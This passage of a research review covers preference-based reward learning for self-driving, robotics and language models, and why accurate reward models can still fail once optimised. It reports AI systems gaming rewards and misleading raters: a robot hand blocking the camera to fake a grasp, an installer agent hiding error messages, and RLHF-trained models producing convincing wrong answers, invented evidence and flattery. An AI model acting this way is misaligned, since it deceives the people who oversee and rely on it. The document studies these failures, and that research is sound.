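The logged drive was preferred in 912 pairs before the removal and 608 afterwards, so it was preferred in all 304 removed pairs. The original annotator also preferred the logged drive in exactly 304 progress-only pairs. Neither paper points out this match, but Sun and colleagues give an example of a removed pair, and its trajectories differ only in progress. If the removed pairs were those 304 progress-only pairs, the faster trajectory is the right answer in every progress-only pair that remains. That would explain why EPDMS improved so much, since it always scores the faster trajectory higher when everything else is equal. It would also make the test easier for DriveJudge, which uses the same rules.

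The two papers also disagree about where the test labels came from. Sun and colleagues write that GPT-4 produced them and people verified them, while Song and colleagues write that one researcher labelled the whole test set. If GPT-4 did produce the labels, the people checking them might have accepted some they wouldn't have chosen themselves. In either case, the 82.8% measures agreement with a small group of researchers on the cases they found clear.

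### Learning from driver takeovers

Drivers supervising a self-driving car give another kind of feedback when they take over. Ren and colleagues collected 11,162 takeovers from vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. About 36% involved navigation, such as a missed turn, 34% involved lane changes and 22% involved avoiding obstacles.

Their program gives a negative label to every moment in the six seconds before a takeover. The label applies to the recorded trajectory over the following six seconds, and training adds the loss

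log(1 + exp(s_log − s_alt)),

where s_log is the recorded trajectory's score and s_alt is a kind of average of the alternatives' scores. This lowers the recorded trajectory's score relative to the others, but it doesn't specify which alternative would have been better.

The label can therefore penalise good driving. A trajectory recorded from one second before a takeover contains one second of the car's driving and five seconds of the driver's correction. Ren and colleagues accept this because the correction often starts too late. They create copies of the correction that start between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier, along with variations on the planner's own proposals, and the scorer scores them all. The highest-scoring option becomes the planner's new training target if it scores clearly higher than the recorded trajectory, which happened for 34% of the moments before takeovers.

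The researchers tested the planner in simulations of 587 difficult scenes:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original planner | 70.9% |
| Imitating the recorded trajectories | 75.3% |
| Adjusting the planner directly to raise the learned score | 77.3% |
| Imitating the improved targets | 81.6% |

Success mostly meant avoiding collisions with other road users, obstacles and kerbs. Other traffic followed its recorded path whatever the car did, so the simulation couldn't show how people would react to the new plans. The results are good evidence that takeovers help a planner avoid crashes, but they offer little evidence about whether passengers would like how it drives.

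A takeover doesn't show what was wrong with the plan, or whether anything was. The driver may have been nervous or wanted a different route. It also doesn't show what the car would have done next. The lack of a takeover is ambiguous too, because a driver may put up with a late lane change or fail to notice a close call.

### Drivers want different things

Even a perfect record of one driver's preferences might not match another's. Hao, Jing and colleagues built StyleDrive, a benchmark that takes driving style into account. According to Song and colleagues, it uses a fine-tuned vision-language model to find scenes that show different styles, and adjusts parts of EPDMS to match the style in each scene.

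Such adjustments can reverse the ranking of two plans. Suppose that passing the parked van scores 1 for progress and 0.5 for caution, while waiting behind it scores 0.4 for progress and 1 for caution. If progress and caution count equally, passing has the higher average, 0.75 to 0.70. For a driver who cares twice as much about caution, waiting has the higher average, 0.80 to 0.67. Both rankings are reasonable, but a scorer that merged the two drivers' preferences would have to favour one of them.

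The pairs that DriveJudge's developers removed may reflect differences of this kind. The original annotator had kept only pairs with a clear preference, but the second group of researchers found no clear preference in about a quarter of them. In their example, one trajectory creeps forward and the other stays still. They treated such labels as noise, but some passengers would probably care about the difference.

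## Why can an accurate preference model lead to bad behaviour when it is optimised?

Researchers usually measure a preference model's accuracy on held-out recorded trajectories. A planner or reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for the behaviour that the model scores highest, which may look nothing like those recordings. A model can therefore be accurate on the recordings and still give its highest scores to terrible behaviour. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) calls this reward misidentification.

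### High accuracy, low success

Tien and colleagues studied three simulated tasks: moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task comes with a reward function written by its designers, which the researchers treated as the true preference. They trained an expert policy on this reward and recorded 324 attempts, varying the share of random actions from 0% to 100%. They then compared every pair of attempts, 52,326 in all, and labelled the one with the higher true reward as better.

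A neural network learned a reward from these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers tested it on 1,770 comparisons among 60 new attempts. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and measured how often each succeeded:

| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
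| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The low success rates were the fault of the learned reward, because the reinforcement learning algorithm had succeeded in finding behaviour that this reward favoured. In the feeding task, the learned reward gave a score of 277 to the policy trained on it and 124 to the policy trained on the true reward, which performed the task far better. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

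The test was probably too easy to reveal this. Most pairs contained attempts with different amounts of random action, so the network could often pick the better one by detecting which was less random. In Reacher, it correctly ranked an attempt in which the arm folded below one in which the arm reached the target. But it gave a much higher score to a folded arm that was spinning very fast, and the policy learned to spin.

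### The spoon behind the head

In almost every recorded feeding attempt, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Let x be the spoon's position in centimetres along this line, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward includes a penalty for distance from the mouth, so this part of it behaves like −|x|. The network learned something closer to x itself:

| Position of the spoon | x | Score for being close | Score for a high x |
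|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 cm behind the mouth | +30 | −30 | +30 |

The two rules give identical scores as long as the spoon stays in front of the face, so comparing such attempts cannot distinguish the rules. But the learned rule's score keeps rising after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

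Unlike the ambiguity caused by reward shaping, this one would disappear if the data included enough attempts with the spoon behind the head. Such attempts are rare because an expert, even one that takes some random actions, has little reason to move the spoon there.

The spinning arm has a similar explanation. In the recorded attempts, faster movement was correlated with slightly higher reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. A weight of 0.01 would add 0.05 to the score at a speed of 5, but 1 at a speed of 100. The recordings contained little fast spinning, so this error had almost no effect on the network's test results.

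### Distractors, noise and missing information

Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the motor commands. The network also received the joint angles, the arm's speed and the target's coordinates, which Tien and colleagues call distractors. Removing the distractors greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, because the network had misused the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which does matter to the person.

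Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built distractors into small grid worlds. In one, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal, and the water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In attempts where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water is a sign of success, but the agent could also calm the water by stopping anywhere else. With standard training, some runs learned to reward reaching the goal and others learned to reward still water, depending on the random seed, because the comparisons were consistent with both. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that asking people for the reason behind each choice reduces this confusion.

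Tien and colleagues also added several kinds of noise to the preferences. In one version, a simulated person chose by the Boltzmann formula and got about 3% of the comparisons wrong. Test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect answers, but the resulting policies were far worse. Some models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out data led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on fewer comparisons.

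To find out why, the researchers measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, using a distance that ignores differences in scale and shaping. For the feeding task, they calculated it twice, once on the states in the training data and once on the states that a policy visited during reinforcement learning:

| Preferences used to train the reward | Distance on training data | Distance during reinforcement learning |
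|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The reward model trained on noisy preferences was closer to the true reward on the kind of data the researchers had, but further from it in the situations the policy reached. Testing on held-out recordings measures accuracy only on the kind of data the researchers had.

Missing information did even more damage. In one version of the feeding task, learning from preferences led to 97% success, but this fell to 4% when the researchers hid the food from the reward model. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even though it couldn't detect the food either. The failure therefore came from the reward model, which, without information about the food, couldn't account for why some attempts were better.

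The model sometimes failed even when it had all the relevant information. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the itch, moves far enough from its last point of contact and doesn't press too hard. The network's inputs included everything needed to work this out, but it still failed with more data, more capacity, no distractors and perfect preferences. Performance improved sharply only when the researchers added a feature that directly recorded whether the robot had scratched.

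HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, was a partial exception. With 7,140 or more comparisons, the learned reward no longer clearly favoured bad policies over good ones. The researchers think this is because the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input. All these experiments used simulated preferences, so they show that misidentification can happen even without the complications of human judgement.

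### Training a second policy on a finished reward model

In Christiano and colleagues' method, the reward model and the policy train together, and the usual measure of success is how well that policy performs. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested whether the finished reward model could also train a new policy. They froze it, used it to train a new policy from scratch, and measured that policy's performance with the true reward.

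In one HalfCheetah experiment, researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, up to a total of 8 million steps. With more training, the original policy performed better, but new policies trained on the finished reward model performed worse. The researchers trained ten reward models for each training length and five new policies on each reward model, so the pattern is probably not due to a few unlucky runs.

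The researchers hypothesise that the cause is a lack of bad examples. A well-practised policy produces mostly good running, so the person rarely compares clips of bad running with slightly less bad running. A new policy starts by flailing, and the reward model would have little basis for telling which kinds of flailing are improvements. The researchers didn't find the same effect of practice in a small grid world.

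Optimisation sometimes failed for a different reason in the grid world, which has two rooms joined by a doorway and rewards the agent for staying in the inner one. The original policy usually stayed there, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room, and the network gave some states in the outer room high scores by accident. Some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, and some of those earned close to nothing. Averaging five reward networks removed these failures, because the networks' accidental high scores partly cancelled out.

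Good behaviour from the policy trained alongside a reward model is weak evidence that the reward model is correct, because each round of comparisons includes the policy's latest behaviour. When the policy starts to exploit an error, the next round can correct it. A frozen reward model gets no such corrections. McKinney and colleagues point out that people who only need a policy for the training environment can keep the policy and discard the reward model. But reuse was supposed to be the main advantage of a learned reward over imitation.

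### Picking the best of many plans

Optimising an imperfect score can go wrong in two different ways, which a simple calculation can separate. Suppose each plan's true value is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its score is that value plus an error drawn from the same distribution. However, one plan in 1,000 is flawed, with a true value of −5 and a score of 20. The shortcut through the ambulance bay was one such plan. A planner generates n plans and carries out the one with the highest score.

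Without flawed plans, the score's variance is 2 and the true value accounts for half of it, so a plan that scores s has an average true value of s/2. Let m be the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest score then averages √2 · m, and the chosen plan's true value averages half of that, m/√2. For 1,000 plans, m is 3.24, so on average the chosen plan scores 4.6 and has a true value of 2.3.

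With flawed plans, the planner picks a flawed one whenever there is one to pick. The chance that n plans include none is 0.999ⁿ, so the chosen plan's expected true value is

0.999ⁿ · m/√2 − 5 · (1 − 0.999ⁿ).

For 1,000 plans, this is 0.37 × 2.3 − 5 × 0.63, or about −2.3. The table gives averages for searches of different sizes:

| Plans considered | True value of the best ordinary plan | True value of the chosen plan, no flawed plans | True value of the chosen plan, with flawed plans | Score of the chosen plan, with flawed plans |
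|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | −2.3 | 14.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | −5.0 | 20.0 |

Ordinary error makes the planner miss the best plan. In the search of 1,000 plans, the plan it chooses has a true value 0.9 lower than the best plan's. But a larger search still finds better plans. Both results depend on large errors being extremely rare, as they are in a normal distribution. When some plans are flawed, a larger search helps only up to about 45 plans, where the chosen plan's true value averages 1.3. Beyond that, a larger search mainly makes the planner more likely to find a flawed plan.

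The flawed plans would barely change the scorer's measured accuracy. It puts 75% of pairs in the right order without them and 74.85% with them, because only about one pair in 500 contains a flawed plan. A test set of 60 plans, the number of attempts in Tien and colleagues' test, would contain no flawed plans 94% of the time.

Improving the scorer on ordinary plans wouldn't solve the problem either. A scorer with no error except on the flawed plans would order 99.8% of pairs correctly, but the plan it scored highest out of 1,000 would still have an average true value of −2.0.

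### Goodhart's law and overoptimisation

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Both kinds of error in the example fit the law, because searching for high scores selects plans whose scores are too high. In a search of 1,000 plans, the score overstates the chosen plan's value by 2.3 on average with ordinary error alone, and by 25 whenever the planner picks a flawed plan. But only the flawed plans make further optimisation harmful, so an engineer can't tell from the law alone when to stop.

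In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied harmful optimisation in language models. They used one reward model, the gold model, in place of human judges and trained other reward models on its preferences. When they optimised a language model against one of these learned reward models, that model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. The example with flawed plans shows the same pattern, but this doesn't mean that language models' reward models contain errors as extreme as the one in the example, since many moderate errors could produce a similar curve.

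### Evidence that accuracy helps

Lee and colleagues found more encouraging results when they developed RoboReward: more accurate reward models tended to produce better robot policies. They trained a vision-language model to score simulated robot attempts from 1 to 5, then measured the average error on held-out attempts for the model before training and for copies saved at several stages of training. They used each version as the reward for improving a robot policy that had already learned from demonstrations. Across three tasks, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.83, which means a straight-line fit accounts for about 69% of the variation in performance.

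Liang and colleagues found a similar relationship with simplified versions of Robometer. The version that ranked held-out attempts best also trained policies fastest on two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a way to improve the task instructions given to a vision-language model, and the better instructions raised policies' success rates by up to 40%. Policies trained with most of the other vision-language rewards in the paper's comparison almost never succeeded, on tasks where the true reward led to success rates of 60–80%.

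These experiments compare reward models with one another, whereas Tien and colleagues compare a learned reward with the true one. The two kinds of result can occur together, as they did in the feeding task:

| Comparisons used for training | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 780 | 89.1% | 6% |
| 7,140 | 96.0% | 44% |
| 52,326 | 97.6% | 60% |

The correlation between accuracy and success in these three rows is 0.99, higher than the one Lee and colleagues found. Yet the most accurate reward model gave its highest scores to bad feeding. Accuracy was therefore useful for ranking the reward models but a poor guide to whether the best one was good enough.

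Test accuracy isn't always a good guide even for choosing between models. In Reacher, increasing the number of comparisons from 7,140 to 52,326 raised test accuracy from 96.2% to 96.6%, while the policy's true return fell from −12 to −43. The reward models in Lee and colleagues' study ranged from untrained to fully trained, which makes a high correlation more likely, so the correlation of 0.83 probably overstates how well accuracy distinguishes between two good models. Most of the models were also the same network saved at different points in training, so the comparison might not reveal an error they all shared.

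*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical result by Fluri and co-workers (2025) that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation.

### The wrong drawer

In these robot studies, a reward model counts as useful if it makes the robot succeed more often. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) warns that a better policy doesn't by itself show that the reward is faithful to the task. Luo and colleagues found a clear example of this with Robometer and RoboReward.

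Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. It started with a policy trained without any learned reward, which opened the correct drawer 17% of the time. In another 14% of attempts, it failed and opened the upper drawer instead. The researchers then trained the policy on different rewards and measured the changes in percentage points:

| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
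|---|---|---|
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |

Both learned rewards appear to have worked if we look only at the success rate. The same thing happened when the policies ran on a real robot arm. Training with Robometer raised success from 11% to 18%, but also raised wrong-drawer failures from 8% to 24%. Training with the true reward raised success to 20% and wrong-drawer failures only to 10%.

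The usual accuracy check would not have revealed the problem either. If we pick one success and one failure at random from the starting policy's attempts, Robometer gives the success a higher score 85% of the time. When the failure is a wrong-drawer attempt, this falls to 54%, barely better than guessing. The overall figure is still high because wrong-drawer attempts make up only 17% of the failures, and Robometer orders the other pairs correctly about 91% of the time.

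Even so, Robometer's average score was slightly higher for successes than for wrong-drawer failures. To explain why both became more common, Luo and colleagues use a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the ideal new policy produces each trajectory τ with probability

P_new(τ) = P_start(τ) · exp(k · score(τ)) / Z,

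where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number k measures the strength of optimisation, and it is larger when the penalty is smaller. While k is small, any outcome whose average score is above the overall average becomes more common.

We can see this by giving every attempt the average score of its group and setting k to 2:

| Outcome | Average Robometer score | Share at the start | Share with k = 2 |
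|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drawer | 0.64 | 17% | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14% | 23% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 47% |

Most failures at the start make little progress and score badly, so attempts involving either the correct or the wrong drawer score well above the average of 0.32, and both replace the other failures. After the real training, the shares of correct-drawer and wrong-drawer attempts were 27% and 25%, fairly close to this rough calculation.

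Luo and colleagues also used the idea to make predictions about a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy cube. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so decoy stacks mainly replaced correct ones. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in one particular position. Before training, the researchers predicted that decoy stacks would become more common in one of three arrangements. They rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

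In all nine studies, including these three and several with a modified reward, the researchers predicted the direction correctly. They made seven of the nine predictions before training. This is good evidence for their explanation, although it covers only two tasks.

A robot's success rate can rise even when the scores it is trained on are very inaccurate. In Liang and colleagues' experiment with the bowl in the dish rack, the robot improved even though 45 of the 51 attempts that RoboReward 4B labelled successful during training were failures.

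### Why some studies find failure and others improvement

The studies differ in which failures their training data contained, how hard they optimised the score and what policy they started from. None of them varied all three separately, so we can only infer how much each one matters.

How well the training data covers failures probably matters a great deal. The learned feeding reward failed in a region with few recorded attempts, and the finished reward model for the running robot had been trained on little bad running. Liang and colleagues found that adding failed attempts to Robometer's training data improved both its rankings and the policies it trained. But the number of failures matters less than whether they include the mistakes that optimisation will produce. Tien and colleagues' data had plenty of failures, since some attempts consisted entirely of random actions, but hardly any in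 which the spoon was behind the head.

Tien and colleagues tried to fill such gaps in coverage by collecting examples during optimisation. In each of 50 rounds, they added comparisons that involved ten attempts by the latest policy. Test error stayed low, but the policies still behaved badly. Ten attempts per round might have been too few, or the network might not have been able to learn the right reward from the features it had.

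The strength of optimisation could also explain part of the difference. In the formula above, a small k makes every outcome that scores above average more common, including successes, while a large k favours the outcomes with the highest scores. If wrong-drawer attempts score highest, they start to replace successes, and the success rate falls. Luo and colleagues observed this in two runs of a more restricted version of the drawer task. With less optimisation, the same reward model might have looked useful. McKinney and colleagues cite related work by Pan and co-workers on hand-written rewards, in which more capable agents sometimes scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true reward.

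Starting from a pretrained policy can limit the damage by restricting what the robot can do. Lee and colleagues left the pretrained policy unchanged and learned only which random noise to feed into it. A policy trained on demonstrations turns that noise into movements that mostly resemble the demonstrations, so it is unlikely to produce anything like the spinning arm that Tien and colleagues' policy learned from scratch. The optimised behaviour stayed fairly close to the recordings, which may be an important reason why accuracy on recorded attempts was such a good guide in Lee and colleagues' simulations.

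A pretrained policy is neither necessary nor sufficient for good results. Liang and colleagues' simulated robots learned from scratch, and the more accurate reward still worked better, though the researchers tested only two tasks, which they chose because reinforcement learning could solve them. Luo and colleagues also tested frozen policies, where the optimiser could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences. Failures involving the wrong object still became more common in 11 of 20 training runs. A pretrained robot already opens the wrong drawer now and then, so restricting it to familiar behaviour doesn't prevent this failure.

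## When do human judgements of trajectories differ from what people want?

The reward models in the drawer study made a mistake that a person would not have made, since anyone watching could have seen that the robot opened the wrong drawer. But people misjudge trajectories too, and a preference model that reproduces their judgements perfectly also reproduces their mistakes. Knowing how a rater compares clips, for instance by regret, does not help if the rater is wrong about what happened in them.

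### Raters who can't see everything

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that had to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The people comparing clips couldn't see the difference, so they rewarded the trick. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

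Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse the general problem. A rater sees only an observation o of a trajectory, such as a video or a log file, and forms a belief B(τ | o) about which trajectory τ produced it. The rater then judges the observation by its apparent return,

R_obs(o) = Σ B(τ | o) · R(τ).

Standard training assumes that the rater saw everything, so it learns the apparent return instead of the true one. With unlimited comparisons, it favours the policy that looks best to the rater.

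In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, a software agent has to install a program, and the user sees only a log. The agent can switch off error messages. Suppose installation works half the time and that a success is worth 6, skipping the job 0 and a visible failure −5. A hidden failure is worth −7, because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix. When the log is empty, the user thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it skipped the job, so the apparent return is 0.2 × (−7) = −1.4.

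| What the agent does | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | −0.5 | 2.3 |
| Skips the job | 0 | −1.4 |

Even though hiding errors is the worst choice, it looks like the best one to the user unless they think an empty log means a hidden failure at least 71% of the time.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if both its apparent return and raters' average overestimate of its trajectories are higher than for the truly best policy. Here the average overestimate is 2.8 when the agent hides errors and zero when it shows them. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive.

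Suspicious raters cause a different problem, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. A policy shows overjustification if its true return is lower than the best policy's, but raters underestimate its trajectories less. Suppose a second installation always works and leaves an empty log. It is worth 6 to the user, who thinks there is an even chance that the agent skipped the job and so values it at only 3. A long, detailed log would prove that the agent did the work. If having to read the log lowers the installation's value by 1, the agent gets 5 with the log instead of 3 without it, so it learns to produce logs that the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

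"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that deceptive inflation, overjustification or both must occur whenever the policy that looks best isn't truly the best and the truly best policy doesn't look the best, as long as each state always produces the same observation. A policy's apparent return equals its true return, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return than the truly best policy but a lower true return, so it must have a larger average overestimate, which is deceptive inflation, or a smaller average underestimate, which is overjustification.

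With an exact model of what raters believe, a training program could try to correct for those beliefs. In four small simulated tests, standard training never found the best policy, while training with this correction found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The correction can fail because the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The user's feedback therefore reveals only the average value of those two cases, and a reward that strongly favours switching off the messages fits that feedback as well as the correct reward does. In practice, raters' beliefs are rarely known, so showing raters more is usually easier, as OpenAI did with the white lines.

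### Approval without correctness

Language model developers use much the same method as Christiano and colleagues, with written answers instead of video clips. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater can see the whole answer but may not have time to check it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes answers better or only more convincing. One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice, and the other was to write a program to solve a problem. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one fitted to general preferences between chatbots' answers and the other to judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model when its programs passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study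 had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers to judge answers within three minutes and 10 students to judge programs within ten. Nobody knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The model's correctness barely changed, but people's judgements did:

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
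|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in the difficulty of the problems can't explain the increase. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they weren't putting in less effort. After RLHF, wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. When the researchers used true correctness as the reward, the model became more accurate and misled people much less often.

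Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the question-answering experiments. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The language model saw only the first 482 tokens (pieces of words) of passages that average about 5,000 tokens. In 86–88% of cases this wasn't enough to determine the answer, so the model could learn little except how to sound right. The training software also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

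They repeated the training with the general reward, a newer language model, full passages and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% (guessing would give 50%). When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to 50%, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with people, the task-specific reward or the programming experiment.

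In a reply posted with the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues answer that training software often shortens text, and that they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people with no time to read it. This is a reasonable way to study raters who can't check everything, but it doesn't justify also hiding most of the passage from the model that had to answer. The human results are still good evidence that people approved more wrong outputs from these models, but weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback.

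People can also prefer a worse answer even when they could easily have checked it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters tended to prefer responses that matched a user's existing beliefs. Training on such preferences sometimes made models agree with users rather than tell the truth. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

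### People who want different things

Even if every rater judges correctly, combining their answers can produce a misleading score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. It can mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families pay for college, or use the space for something else. Suppose 80% of the raters have high incomes and lose 1 from the mention, while the other 20% have low incomes and gain 10. The average effect is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, so mentioning the grant is better overall even though most raters lose from it.

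But 80% of comparisons favour the answer that leaves out the grant. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all of them predicts that rate exactly, by scoring the answer without the grant log(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.4 higher. A chatbot trained on that score would stop mentioning the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the raters' incomes hidden context, meaning information that affects people's answers but isn't available to the preference model.

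Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from anonymous comparisons, so fitting the same comparisons differently would not reliably fix this. If the low-income students gained only 2, they would give the same answers, but the average effect would be −0.4. The usual method ranks options by their average value if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every option, but here the disagreement is specific to the grant.

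With more than two options, the usual method ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to the others. Suppose a self-driving car can pass an obstacle quickly, pass it carefully or stop. Three of five passengers rank quick first, then careful, then stop, and the other two rank careful first, then stop, then quick. The passengers compare each pair of plans equally often.

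| Plan | Preferred to quick | Preferred to careful | Preferred to stopping | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Careful | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Stop | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

The careful plan gets the highest score, although most passengers prefer the quick one to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of Borda count, but the careful plan may well be the better compromise here. A more awkward problem is that the ranking depends on which alternatives the researchers include. If they removed the option to stop from the comparisons, the quick plan would score highest.

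Raters can also gain by lying. If the three passengers who like the quick plan falsely claimed to prefer stopping to passing carefully, the careful plan's score would fall to 0.4 and the quick plan would win with 0.6.

To detect hidden disagreement, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model that gives each option a distribution of scores instead of a single one. In the simpler version, option a has a mean μ_a and a standard deviation σ_a, and the probability that a rater prefers it to option b is

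P(a ≻ b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The model can learn the spread without knowing who gave which answer. If half the raters love an option and half hate it, it wins about half its comparisons against good and bad alternatives alike. A single score can't explain this, but a wide distribution can.

One test of the method used a dataset of chatbot responses. Raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but the data given to the model didn't show which criterion they had used. When models were trained on helpfulness judgements alone, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores. The figure was 77% for harmlessness judgements alone and 53% for the combined data. The drop correctly indicated that the combined data lacked information that had affected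 the judgements.

The researchers then tested how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a harmful response from a chatbot. A standard model trained on the combined data did this 25.1% of the time. A distributional model did it 32.1% of the time when the researchers compared average scores, but only 13.4% when they compared the scores at the bottom 1% of each distribution. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2% with both methods, slightly below the standard model's 68.2%.

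Judging responses by the bottom of the score distribution works well here because a response that is helpful but dangerous should lose. It would work less well for the Pell Grant if the lowest scores came from students who were only mildly annoyed to see it mentioned. The model can show that people disagree about an option, as drivers do about speed and caution, but somebody still has to decide whose view should count for more.

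### Preferences that change

People can also disagree with their earlier selves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. A preference model could predict both requests correctly and still not determine which one the assistant should follow.

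It gets harder if the system can change what people want. Carroll and colleagues write the reward as R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the outside world. In their example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He starts out disliking them, so the first one has a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that has a reward of +100. If leaving them out is always worth 0, ten recommendations have these totals:

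| What the system does | Judged by Bob's preferences at each moment | Judged by Bob's original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Never shows conspiracy theories | 0 | 0 |
| Always shows them | +800 | −1,000 |

Recommender systems that learn from clicks are closest to the first way of judging, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. A system that plans far enough ahead would therefore change what Bob wants, even if it correctly predicted his reaction to every recommendation.

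Using only Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but it would also stop him from changing for the better. If he had been a conspiracy theorist from the start, the recommender would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues imagine a similar problem with a therapy chatbot whose reward model reflects what a user, Charlie, wants at the start. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot would encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

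Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define the right objective when preferences change. Each one either rewards some influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that the system should do nothing in many situations. They illustrate the difficulty with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate being a poet. Whether or not the assistant does so, one version of Derek will regret its choice. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory that covers such cases.

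### Is there a true preference to miss?

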